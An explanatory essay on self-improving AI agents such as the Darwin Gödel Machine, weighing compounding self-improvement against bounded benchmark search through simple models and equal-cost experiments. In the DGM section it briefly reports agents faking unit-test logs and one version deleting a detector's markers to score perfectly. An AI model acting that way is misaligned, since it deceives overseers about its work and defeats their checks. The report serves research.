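# How to tell compounding self-improvement in AI agents from bounded benchmark search

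## Agents that rewrite themselves, and two readings of their rising scores

A self-improving AI agent is a program that uses a language model to change its own code, prompts or tools so that it does its tasks better. As early as 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would bring about an "intelligence explosion". The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites any part of itself once it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real software. Language models have made a cruder procedure practical, in which the program edits itself, a script runs the edited version on a test, and versions that do well become starting points for more edits. Test scores rise, sometimes by a lot, and researchers disagree about what the rise means.

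An agent of this kind consists of a language model and a harness. The language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. The harness, also called the scaffold, is the prompts, tools, memory and control logic through which the model sees a task and acts on it. A model is frozen if its weights stay the same while the harness changes. A self-improvement loop is the repeated cycle of editing, testing and keeping some versions for further edits. The improver, which some papers call the meta agent, proposes and makes the changes, while another part of the system solves the tasks. One program can do both jobs, and much of the disagreement is about what happens when it does.

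### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, presents a loop of this kind, called the DGM. They replaced Schmidhuber's demand for proof with a test that scores the edited agent on a coding benchmark.

The first agent was deliberately simple, so that any improvement would be easy to see. It consisted of a frozen model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other could only display or overwrite whole files.

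1. The system picks a parent from the archive, which is the store of earlier versions.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a software issue. It also sees the benchmark's hidden tests for that task, which the agent never does.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
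4. The child attempts benchmark tasks, and its score goes on record.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

Parents are not simply the top scorers. Each version in the archive has a weight,

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of benchmark tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A version that solves half the tasks and has no children weighs 0.5. After nine working children it weighs 0.05, which is about what a childless version that solves only a fifth of the tasks weighs (0.047). So weak versions get their turn, and this mattered in practice: the line of descent that led to the best agent on one benchmark dipped twice, at iterations 4 and 56, where a child scored worse than its parent.

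Zhang and colleagues scored agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix real issues from public Python projects, and they used a subset in which people had checked that every task is solvable. Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. Because full runs were expensive, they tested agents in stages. On SWE-bench, each new agent attempted ten tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code. It attempted another 140 only if it solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked in the archive's top two.

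After 80 iterations, the best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, where the agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that had guided the search, a first hint that selecting agents by their score on a set of tasks inflates the winner's score on those tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

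Later systems have scored higher. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached 93.9% on SWE-bench by 2026, according to Deep Tech Stars' *Recursive self-improvement, explained*. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) introduced a cheaper successor to the DGM that scored 35% on Polyglot in about five hours, using the same o3-mini. The DGM is still interesting because of where its 30-point gain came from.

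Some of the gains came from good engineering, such as a tool the loop added that let the agent view a file by lines and replace a single string. Others came from changes to the workflow, such as having the agent make several attempts at a task and a model choose the best, or having the agent take its earlier attempts into account. Making several attempts uses more computation on each task, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the first one, though cost and score were not closely related.

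The DGM could edit anything in the agent's own Python code, which covers its tools, prompts and workflow. It could not touch the model's weights, the upkeep of the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the benchmarks, or the step in which o1 decides what to work on next. The improver was therefore only half open to improvement. The agent that wrote each change was itself a product of the loop, while the instruction it followed came from a procedure that people had written by hand. (*Hyperagents*, a 2026 successor by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), makes that step editable too, and a Cambridge project, which University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) calls preliminary, lets the evaluators evolve.)

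A score on a fixed test can also rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes agents that faked a log of unit tests that had never run. When the researchers set the loop to reduce this fault, one version got a perfect score by deleting the markers their detector relied on.

### The compounding reading

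On the compounding reading, an edit that makes the agent better at its tasks also makes it better at finding the next edit, so gains build on earlier gains and the loop could scale.

The argument for compounding is simple and fairly good. Changing a coding agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, with no extra machinery. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption of their work, whereas Sakana AI presents it as something the results show. A control experiment supports it. In that experiment, the original agent made all the edits, so the improver never improved. That version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the full system, and its gains tapered off early. Only 32.5% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% for the full system. Zhang and colleagues also envisage agents that rewrite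 their own training scripts, which would improve the model as well as the harness.

Jeff Clune, a senior author of the DGM paper, has since co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to pursue the idea. In an interview with Der Spiegel, he put the chance of self-improving AI at around 10% within two years and 50% within five (Martin Schlak, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, 2026). Others apply the idea more broadly, to a loop that runs through a whole AI company. Anthropic's Jack Clark said in Axios that he expects AI progress to speed up in the coming years (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called AI's help to human researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Evidence for this broader claim doesn't necessarily bear on the DGM, or vice versa.

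### The bounded-search reading

On the bounded-search reading, the loop finds good settings within a limited space for a fixed test, then runs out of improvements to find. It searches well, but its early successes do not make later ones easier.

The case for bounded search starts with the frozen model, which can do only so much, however good its tools. The benchmark also has a top score, and agents tend to solve the easy tasks first. Progress is usually plotted as a best-so-far curve, which shows the highest score any version has reached up to a given iteration. This curve can never fall, and it would rise for a while even if every edit were a random variation on the first agent, since the best of 80 tries usually beats the best of ten. The control experiment supports both readings. An improver that never improved still raised the SWE-bench score by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full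 run, at an estimated cost of about $10,000, less than half that of the full run.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, define harness evolution as "an iterative search procedure". They ask whether its gains reflect better harness design or come mainly from repeated sampling, meaning more attempts at the same tasks. They don't dismiss the method for long games, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims it is more than search.

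Two surveys make a similar distinction. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, separate "bounded self-refinement", which is judged by a fixed external evaluator and converges, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. They classify nearly all of the 1,250 papers they collected as bounded self-refinement. Wen and colleagues (2026), in a survey with the same main title, acknowledge that some systems have become better at producing updates in limited settings. They find no reliable acceleration so far, and warn that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement.

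### Between the two

Both readings are extreme, and a real loop could fit the first for a time and then the second. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the harness to the workshop. Better tools let the hands do more without making them more dexterous. In their example, an agent writes a script that isolates tests, then reuses it in later rounds to check patches that it could not check before. This is compounding of a sort, because one edit makes others possible, but the frozen model still sets a ceiling. They specify an experiment that would test this hypothesis by holding the model fixed and adding harness capabilities one at a time, but they did not run it.

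Compounding could also be real but weak. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that a runaway loop would have to be closed and yield more each round than the last, without losing its gains to friction. Lambert accepts that models now help to improve models, but expects friction to prevent these conditions from being met and progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

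### Why forecasts depend on the answer

If the number of human researchers and the stock of computer chips stopped growing, AI progress could slow down, hold its pace or speed up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish these three outcomes in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and call the last one self-sustaining acceleration. The outcome depends on how strongly current capability contributes to the next improvement, which can change over time. Acceleration can begin and later stop, for instance when human labour, data or computing power for experiments becomes the bottleneck.

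If the bounded-search reading is right, a forecaster should treat a loop like the DGM as an extra gain on top of each new model. That gain may be large, but the pace of progress still depends on whatever produces new models, chiefly people and hardware. If the compounding reading is right, a loop could shorten the time to each next advance without more people or hardware, and a forecast that extends past trends would underestimate the pace of progress. Nobody can tell which reading is right by extending the DGM's curve, because after 80 iterations a process that is about to level off can look much like one that will keep improving.

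Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI systems might rapidly get better at optimizing AI research benchmarks without getting better at the broader range of economically valuable work. Such narrow compounding would matter a lot to AI companies but, at first, much less to everyone else.

The answer also matters for oversight. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues observe that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training. If rewriting the harness can extend what a frozen model does, a system may gain abilities without the retraining that would prompt a new assessment.

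Six kinds of observation bear on the choice between the readings:

- Gains against plain search at equal cost. If an unchanged harness does as well when it gets the same computation and the same feedback, then the self-editing contributed little beyond extra attempts.
- Gains per iteration and per unit of computation. Bounded search implies that they shrink. Compounding implies that they hold up or grow, at least until the test runs out of unsolved tasks.
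- Gains on fresh tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in making or selecting the changes. An agent that has merely adapted to its benchmark will lose much of its lead there.
- Gains in the improver. The direct check is to give an early improver and a late one the same starting agent and the same budget, and see which produces the better descendants.
- Gains that reach training procedures and model weights. A loop that changes only the harness inherits the limits of its model, whereas one that improves training can raise them.
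- The record inside AI companies, where the loop also takes in human researchers, new hardware and successive generations of models.

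## What each reading predicts, in simple mathematical models

An observation helps distinguish the two readings only if it is much more likely under one than the other. The likelihood ratio, which measures this, is the probability of the observation if gains compound divided by its probability if the loop is a bounded search. Multiplying the odds on compounding before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

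Suppose, for illustration, that a best-so-far curve would rise over 80 iterations with probability 0.99 under compounding and 0.95 under bounded search. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so seeing the curve rise should move someone's probability of compounding from 50% to 51%. Suppose also that a late improver would beat an early one, given the same budget and starting agent, with probability 0.8 under compounding and 0.2 under bounded search. That ratio is 4, so seeing the late improver win should move the probability from 50% to 80%.

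A steep curve is not much more informative than a rising one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Ample computing power or human effort can produce fast progress even when feedback is weak, and when feedback has only just become strong enough to amplify itself, progress looks ordinary at first. Better tests have to come from the details of what each reading predicts, which simple mathematical models are enough to work out.

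### Bounded search as repeated draws

In the simplest model of bounded search, each edit produces an agent whose score is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and the loop keeps the best. If the distribution is normal (a bell curve), the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the expected best of 10 draws at 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the expected best of 100 at 2.51. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3.24 for 1,000 draws. So the first 10 draws add 1.54 standard deviations, the next 90 add 0.97, and the next 900 add only 0.73.

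New records also become rare. Each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best of them, so the nth draw sets a record with probability 1/n, whatever the distribution (ties aside). Over 80 draws, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/80, or about five. A plot of the best score so far therefore climbs quickly, then has longer and longer flat stretches. *X-evolve* (2025), which uses a language model to search for programs, similarly describes its typical score curve as rising fast and then gradually slowing.

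Some of that climb can come from chance variation in the measurements. If 80 identical agents each solve 30% of tasks on average, and each is tested once on 60 tasks, the standard deviation of their scores will be about 6 points. The best of the 80 will score around 44%.

*Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) shows how to estimate the expected best of n random trials from any set of measured scores, without assuming the scores follow a bell curve. In its comparison of text classifiers, a simple statistical model had the higher expected best score with fewer than ten trials each, but a neural network overtook it with more. The authors also warn that the estimated curve flattens as it nears the best score in the sample, so the flattening is not evidence of a real ceiling.

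Independent draws explain the DGM's results poorly. The expected best of 80 normal draws is 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so a 30-point rise would require single edits to the first agent to produce scores with a standard deviation of about 12 points, which seems too large. It is more plausible that useful edits accumulated from parent to child. But accumulation isn't the same as compounding, because a search can accumulate improvements without getting better at finding them.

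### Bounded search as a finite stock

A second model of bounded search allows for accumulation. Suppose there is a finite stock of useful edits, all worth the same, and each round finds a fixed share c of those that remain. If S(0) is the starting score and K is the score once the stock runs out, then the score after t rounds is

S(t) = K − (K − S(0)) × (1 − c)^t.

If the score starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and c = 0.1, the score reaches 24% after one round, 46% after ten, 55% after twenty and 59% after forty. Each gain is 90% as large as the one before. In reality some edits are easier to find than others, which makes the early gains larger and spreads the later ones over more rounds.

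The same curve can also describe loops that change a model's weights, so access to the weights does not guarantee compounding. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) builds on the observation that language models are usually better at checking answers than at producing them. In its mathematical model, the gap between the two abilities drives self-training and decays exponentially as training goes on, so the ability to solve problems settles at a limit. Training runs on two sets of mathematics problems support this shape.

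The two versions of bounded search predict different patterns of scores. With independent draws, a child's score does not depend on its parent's, and the best score grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of tries. With a finite stock, higher-scoring parents have higher-scoring children, and each round's gain is a constant fraction of the previous round's.

### Compounding as growth that depends on the level reached

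To model compounding, let A be the system's ability and let the speed of improvement depend on it:

dA/dt = c × A^φ.

The exponent φ is an elasticity, meaning that when A is 1% higher, improvement is φ% faster. Models of AI takeoff use the same quantity for AI research as a whole. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, c × A^(φ − 1). The sign of φ − 1 determines which of three regimes applies. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same three regimes for AI progress overall.

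- If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If φ is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially.
- If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

Starting from A = 1 with c = 0.1, the number of rounds per doubling works out as follows.

| φ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
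|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

In the last row, A becomes infinite after 20 rounds. Nothing physical does that, so the equation must stop holding before then. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that frictions in finite systems typically slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, which bends the curve into an S. They say nobody knows where the curve would bend for automated AI research.

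The slowing regime still has feedback, though it is easy to miss. At φ = 0.5, A rises by 1.25 in the first ten rounds, 1.75 in the next ten and 2.25 in the ten after that. Earlier gains are helping later ones, even though each doubling takes longer. Steps are equal in size at φ = 0 and shrink when φ is below zero. So a loop can compound (φ above 0) without accelerating in the sense that matters for takeoff (φ above 1).

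The exponent also blends two things that an experimenter would want to measure separately. Greater ability makes the system a better researcher, while the easy improvements run out and the remaining ones get harder. Burtsev keeps the two apart with a "reproduction number", modelled on the one for epidemics:

R = χ × a / σ.

Here a is how strongly greater research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. Small gains grow over successive development cycles if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the time to reach a capability threshold from 24 years to about 21. The parameters are assumed, not estimated, but the simulation shows that feedback can speed up progress without sustaining itself.

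In a contest between an early and a late improver, both start from the same agent and face the same remaining improvements. The contest therefore measures the gain in research ability but not the increase in difficulty. A win for the late improver is good evidence against pure bounded search, but it doesn't show that R is above 1. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that gains in the improver over a few generations do not necessarily imply sustained acceleration.

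Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a stricter criterion based on work, meaning counted computation. A round shows "positive recursive gain" if the agent contributes to a successor that needs less work than the agent itself to make another improvement of similar size, or that can make a larger one with the same amount of work. The criterion looks at the next improvement because reaching a fixed score can get easier while going beyond it gets harder. Adding people and machines can speed up progress in calendar time even while the work per improvement rises, so a test for recursive gain should plot ability against work rather than dates.

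### How a capped score bends the curve

The choice of vertical axis matters just as much, because a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. An agent that starts at 20% can gain at most 80 points, however many rounds it runs. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove more generally that if every round raises a quality measure that has a maximum, the gains must shrink towards zero. This holds for any loop, including one whose underlying ability is growing explosively.

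Before that point, a capped score can also make progress look as if it is accelerating. A common way to remove the cap is to convert the success rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which range from minus infinity to plus infinity. Suppose an agent starts at 20% and each round adds 0.5 to its log-odds.

| Round | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | 20.0% | – |
| 1 | −0.89 | 29.2% | 9.2 |
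| 2 | −0.39 | 40.5% | 11.3 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 52.8% | 12.4 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 64.9% | 12.0 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 75.3% | 10.4 |
| 6 | 1.61 | 83.4% | 8.1 |

The gain per round stayed the same on the log-odds scale, but someone who stopped after round 3 would report growing gains, and someone who looked only at rounds 3 to 6 would report diminishing returns.

A third scale is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines as the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) describes METR's statistical model, in which the log-odds of success rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the horizon. If the tasks in the table each take a person one hour, and the slope of that line is 1, the agent's horizon grows from 15 minutes to about five hours in six rounds, multiplying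 by 1.65 each time. The same six rounds therefore form an S-curve when plotted as scores, a straight line as log-odds and an exponential curve as time horizons.

Anyone who chooses the scale after seeing the data can therefore find whichever reading they prefer. Researchers have to choose it beforehand, and it should fit the question. For compounding, the natural choice is the work needed for a comparable next improvement, as in Sunehag's criterion. Burtsev suggests tracking the falling cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard, which is easier to measure. If only a benchmark score is available, converting it to log-odds removes the cap, but doesn't make a narrow test a measure of research ability.

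### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

Even on the right scale, a short run may not be enough. The standard S-curve, the logistic, combines compounding with a ceiling L:

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L).

While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The limit is in the equation from the start but has almost no effect on the early data. A loop of this kind compounds early on and is bounded later, which is why, in the words of Chen and colleagues, "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims.

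*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate k but very little about the ceiling or the inflection point, where growth starts to slow. In one of its examples, nothing slows growth until y reaches half the ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are then identical at first, and even infinitely many noise-free measurements from that stretch could not distinguish them.

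They also tested the easier case where the analyst knows the curve is logistic. In each of 500 trials, they estimated the ceiling from five noisy points taken before the inflection of a curve whose true ceiling was 1. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the growth rate was known. These averages are weak evidence that the method works, because the starting assumption spread the ceiling evenly between 0 and 2, which already averages 1. They also stress that a single trial is far less certain. In practice, such fits tend to put the inflection close to the present. Forecasters have used them for decades to predict an imminent peak in world oil production, while production kept rising.

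One example comes from AI progress itself. METR fitted an exponential to the time horizons of leading models since 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the results for the same 15 models. Its squared error was smaller (27 against 340), and its inflection was in June 2025, already in the past. Ge and colleagues caution that the two fits minimise different kinds of error, and they accept that data alone can't rule out either curve. Given the bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe, one would expect the fit to put the inflection near the present whether or not progress was slowing.

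Suppose an uncapped measure starts at 5 points and grows at about 10% per iteration, but is really following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 60. A sceptic can always propose a slightly slower exponential that passes through the same first and last points, so the test is whether the two curves differ visibly in between. If scores at a given iteration vary between repeat runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes roughly (2.8 × 2 / d)² runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d points at the usual 5% significance level.

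| Iterations observed | Level reached | Largest gap between the curves | Repeat runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.8 | 0.15 | about 1,300 |
| 15 | 19.1 | 0.56 | about 100 |
| 20 | 26.8 | 1.5 | about 14 |
| 30 | 42.3 | 6.1 | 1 |

These are rough planning figures. Pooling the evidence from all iterations would lower them, and noisier scores or an unknown curve shape would raise them. In either case, extra iterations help far more than extra runs, and the test becomes easy only after the curve passes its inflection, which is at iteration 22 here. Sandberg and colleagues discuss, but distrust, a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once the curve reaches a third of its ceiling. In this example, that happens around iteration 15, when the test still takes about 100 runs.

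Repeats are also expensive, at roughly $300,000 for fourteen runs like the DGM's. But one run is a weak basis for comparing methods. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three strategies for evolving programs with language models. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. The best way to divide a budget between more runs and longer ones depended on the strategy, the task and the size of the budget, so there is no standard number of repeats to recommend.

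### Predictions for each kind of observation

The predictions below assume a measure chosen in advance, with work on the horizontal axis.

| Observation | If the loop is a bounded search | If gains compound | Limits of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-so-far curve | Rises, with longer and longer flat stretches | Rises | A rise alone has a likelihood ratio near 1 |
| Lead over plain search at equal cost | Small, or fades as the budget grows | Widens as the budget grows | A clever search can also beat a plain one |
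| Gain per unit of work | Shrinks from early on | Holds up or grows until something runs short | Short runs can't separate an exponential from an S-curve |
| Scores on fresh tasks | Much of the lead may disappear | Most of the lead remains | A bounded search can still find generally useful tools |
| Early and late improver, same starting agent and budget | Do about equally well | The late one does better, and its lead grows over generations | Leaves out how fast improvements get harder |
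| Changes to training and weights | Help for a while, then level off | Each new model speeds up work on the next | One or two generations are too few to show a trend |
| Progress inside AI companies | Follows growth in staff and hardware | Continues to speed up if staff and hardware stop growing | Staff and hardware rarely stop growing |

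## Experiments that compare self-improvement with plain search at equal cost

A self-improvement loop may run its agent hundreds of times on a benchmark before researchers report a score. The basic control is therefore plain search, also called test-time scaling. Researchers leave the harness unchanged and use the same amount of computation to make extra attempts at each task or to revise one attempt repeatedly.

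Both methods must also get the same feedback. The loop has an advantage if it gets unit test results showing which attempts failed and the control does not. The comparison favors the control if tests are used to pick its best attempt, while the loop gets only one attempt with its final harness.

### Five attempts per task, spent four ways

Wang and colleagues compared self-improvement with plain search on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Every method started from the same bare harness, whose only tool ran shell commands, and was allowed five attempts per task.

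- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, each with a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution attempts all the tasks, has the model edit one shared harness in light of the results, and repeats.
- Harness scaling also edits the harness between attempts, but separately for each task.

They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and ran each experiment twice. The methods could use the unit tests in one set of experiments, while the model had to judge its own work in the other. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models.

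| Method | Without tests | With tests, one answer per task | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's evaluations of its own attempts are too noisy to guide edits.

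With tests, parallel sampling leads by 12 points in the middle column, but the two scores measure different things. Parallel sampling uses the tests to find a successful attempt among its five, so its 82.0% is a best-of-five score. Harness evolution's 69.7% is the success rate of single attempts with the chosen harness. The last column gives the fairer comparison, and parallel sampling leads there by three points. Nearly all of that lead comes from GPT-5.4 mini, on which parallel sampling solved 74.1% of tasks and harness evolution 64.6%. The methods were about level on the two larger models.

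Even a tie is evidence against the self-improvement loop, because five rounds of harness edits solved no more tasks than five attempts without edits. A better harness should also raise the single-attempt score, but that score rose by only two points.

Wang and colleagues also evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best version, and tested that version on the remaining 34, which were held out. The original and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2% across the three models. With the evolved harness, Opus scored 1.2 points higher, GPT-5.4 scored the same, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 1.4 points lower. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a real gain of a few points, but there is no sign of a large one.

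If gains compound, the loop's advantage should grow with the budget. Wang and colleagues doubled the budget to ten attempts for Opus, again with unit tests. The share of tasks solved in at least one attempt rose from 84.8% to 88.7% with parallel sampling and from 83.2% to 86.5% with harness evolution, so parallel sampling stayed slightly ahead. However, ten rounds is short compared with the DGM's 80, and a loop that compounds slowly might need more rounds to show an advantage.

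The edits were sensible. Under harness scaling, many recorded a fix for one task, such as installing a specific version of a program. A capable agent could often rediscover these fixes within a single attempt, so storing them saved time but helped solve few new tasks. The agent still failed a core group of hard tasks after every edit.

Even when the searches being compared use equal computation, the finished harness may score higher only because it uses more computation on each task. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Harness-Delta Attribution* by giving the original harness as much computation per task as the evolved one used. If the evolved harness made ten times as many model calls, for example, the original might get ten attempts and a majority vote. They also removed any shortcuts they could find that exploited quirks of the benchmark. Across 21 combinations of model,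 benchmark and method with a significant gain, extra computation explained 14% of the gain on average and shortcuts explained 54%. At most the remaining third could reflect a generally better harness.

The results for the loops were better in software engineering. In the five SWE-bench cases with a significant gain, 54% to 100% of the gain remained after both corrections. But two of those five harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks, and evolution produced no gain for Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study.

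### Where editing the harness beat plain search

Wang and colleagues suspected that a better harness could do little to improve results on Terminal-Bench. Agents already solve most of its tasks, usually with just a shell and a short prompt, and the remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning. Developers may also have trained their models with the benchmark in mind. So they compared sequential refinement with harness scaling on long games, which are hard and unfamiliar to the models and provide a lot of feedback. In harness scaling, each edited harness is used for a single game.

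In ARC-AGI-3, the player must discover the rules and goals of small visual games. On the 25 public games, with up to 2,000 moves in each, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could edit the harness as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. Both gains are about 80%. When the models could edit only their written notes, Opus scored 59.3 and Terra scored 25.9. Much of the gain therefore came from new tools and skills.

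Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them about 132 times, so writing a tool helped with many later moves. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading the symbols on the screen. With notes alone, it was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 moves. When it could write tools, it wrote some that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it finished all six levels in 256 moves.

The 80% figure needs some care, though, because the score for a level depends on the square of the ratio between a human's moves and the agent's. An agent that needs 30% fewer moves can therefore double its score. Levels completed per game rose by less than 40%, from 4.5 to 6.2 for Opus and from 3.5 to 4.8 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The budget also counted game moves but not the computation between them, which may have favoured the agents that wrote and ran tools.

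Another comparison used five games from the EdgeBench benchmark, with 12 hours per run and the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex as the starting harnesses. Harness scaling beat sequential refinement by 13.3% with Opus 4.8 and by 8.5% with GPT-5.4, or about 11% overall. That is a respectable gain over well-engineered harnesses, although sequential refinement did better in three of the ten pairings of game and model.

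*BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when agents had four hours to make real programs run faster without breaking them. The experiment covered 50 tasks, with three runs per method.

| Method | Speed relative to the original program |
|---|---|
| Harness evolved beforehand on other tasks | 1.28 times |
| Original harness, never changed | 1.44 times |
| Outside controller revises the harness between attempts | 1.54 times |
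| Agent revises its own harness whenever it chooses | 1.70 times |

The agent that revised its own harness also got better results for the money spent on the model, which partly addresses the concern about uncounted computation. The harness evolved beforehand did worse than one that wasn't evolved, even though the comparison left out the cost of evolving it.

Editing during a task can therefore beat plain search when the task is long and the feedback is good. These comparisons don't show whether the agents also became better at making tools, as compounding would require.

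### How strong simple baselines can be

Self-editing agents belong to a wider family of systems that use language models to evolve programs, many of which have also been tested without a proper control. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested two simple alternatives. Random sampling generates many independent programs with a model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling works in generations, and shows the model a few working programs chosen at random from the previous generation, regardless of how good they are.

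The mathematics experiment gave each method $20 per problem on nine problems, such as packing circles into a square. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source system, on six of the nine, and random sampling matched or beat it on four. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so individual results could be due to chance.

How people posed a problem mattered more than how the system searched. On one problem, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to let the search cover a larger class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482. The improvement came from this human change to the search space, which none of the systems made on its own.

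The second domain was designing agent harnesses for AIME, a mathematics competition. The searches selected harnesses by their scores on the 2024 questions, and the final test used the 2025 questions.

| Source of the harness | Correct on 2025 questions |
|---|---|
| ADAS, an earlier harness-design system | 16.0% |
| Random sampling | 24.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 25.7% |
| Written by hand: ask ten times, take the commonest answer | 28.7% |
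| Random sampling, with promising harnesses tested again before the final choice | 29.0% |

The searches evaluated each harness on so few questions that they tended to select harnesses that had scored well by chance. Testing promising candidates more carefully helped random sampling more than ShinkaEvolve's extra mechanisms did, but the result still only matched a majority vote.

The third domain was ten machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six of the ten, and random sampling did so in three.

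The study shows how high a score plain search can reach, but it can't show whether self-editing compounds, because none of these systems edits its own improver.

A self-improvement loop can do worse when the model is given all of its earlier designs. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) compared three versions of an ADAS-style loop on four sets of questions. When the model was given every earlier design, the resulting agents averaged 52.2% on the test questions. They averaged 55.9% when it was given only the seven starting designs, and 55.2% when it was given the seven best designs so far. Building on earlier results therefore didn't help this loop, at least with the models of 2025.

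### Removing the benchmark from the loop

The opposite control keeps the self-editing but removes the scores. If a loop improves only by keeping the versions that do well on a fixed test, it should stop improving without the scores.

Ren, Rong and colleagues built such a loop, called ELITE, in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026). It runs for ten generations.

1. The model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements.
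2. It makes each improvement in a separate copy of the agent.
3. Scripts discard copies that fail basic checks, such as whether the code runs.
4. The model reads the surviving code and combines compatible changes into one new agent.
5. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes stricter checks of the same kind.

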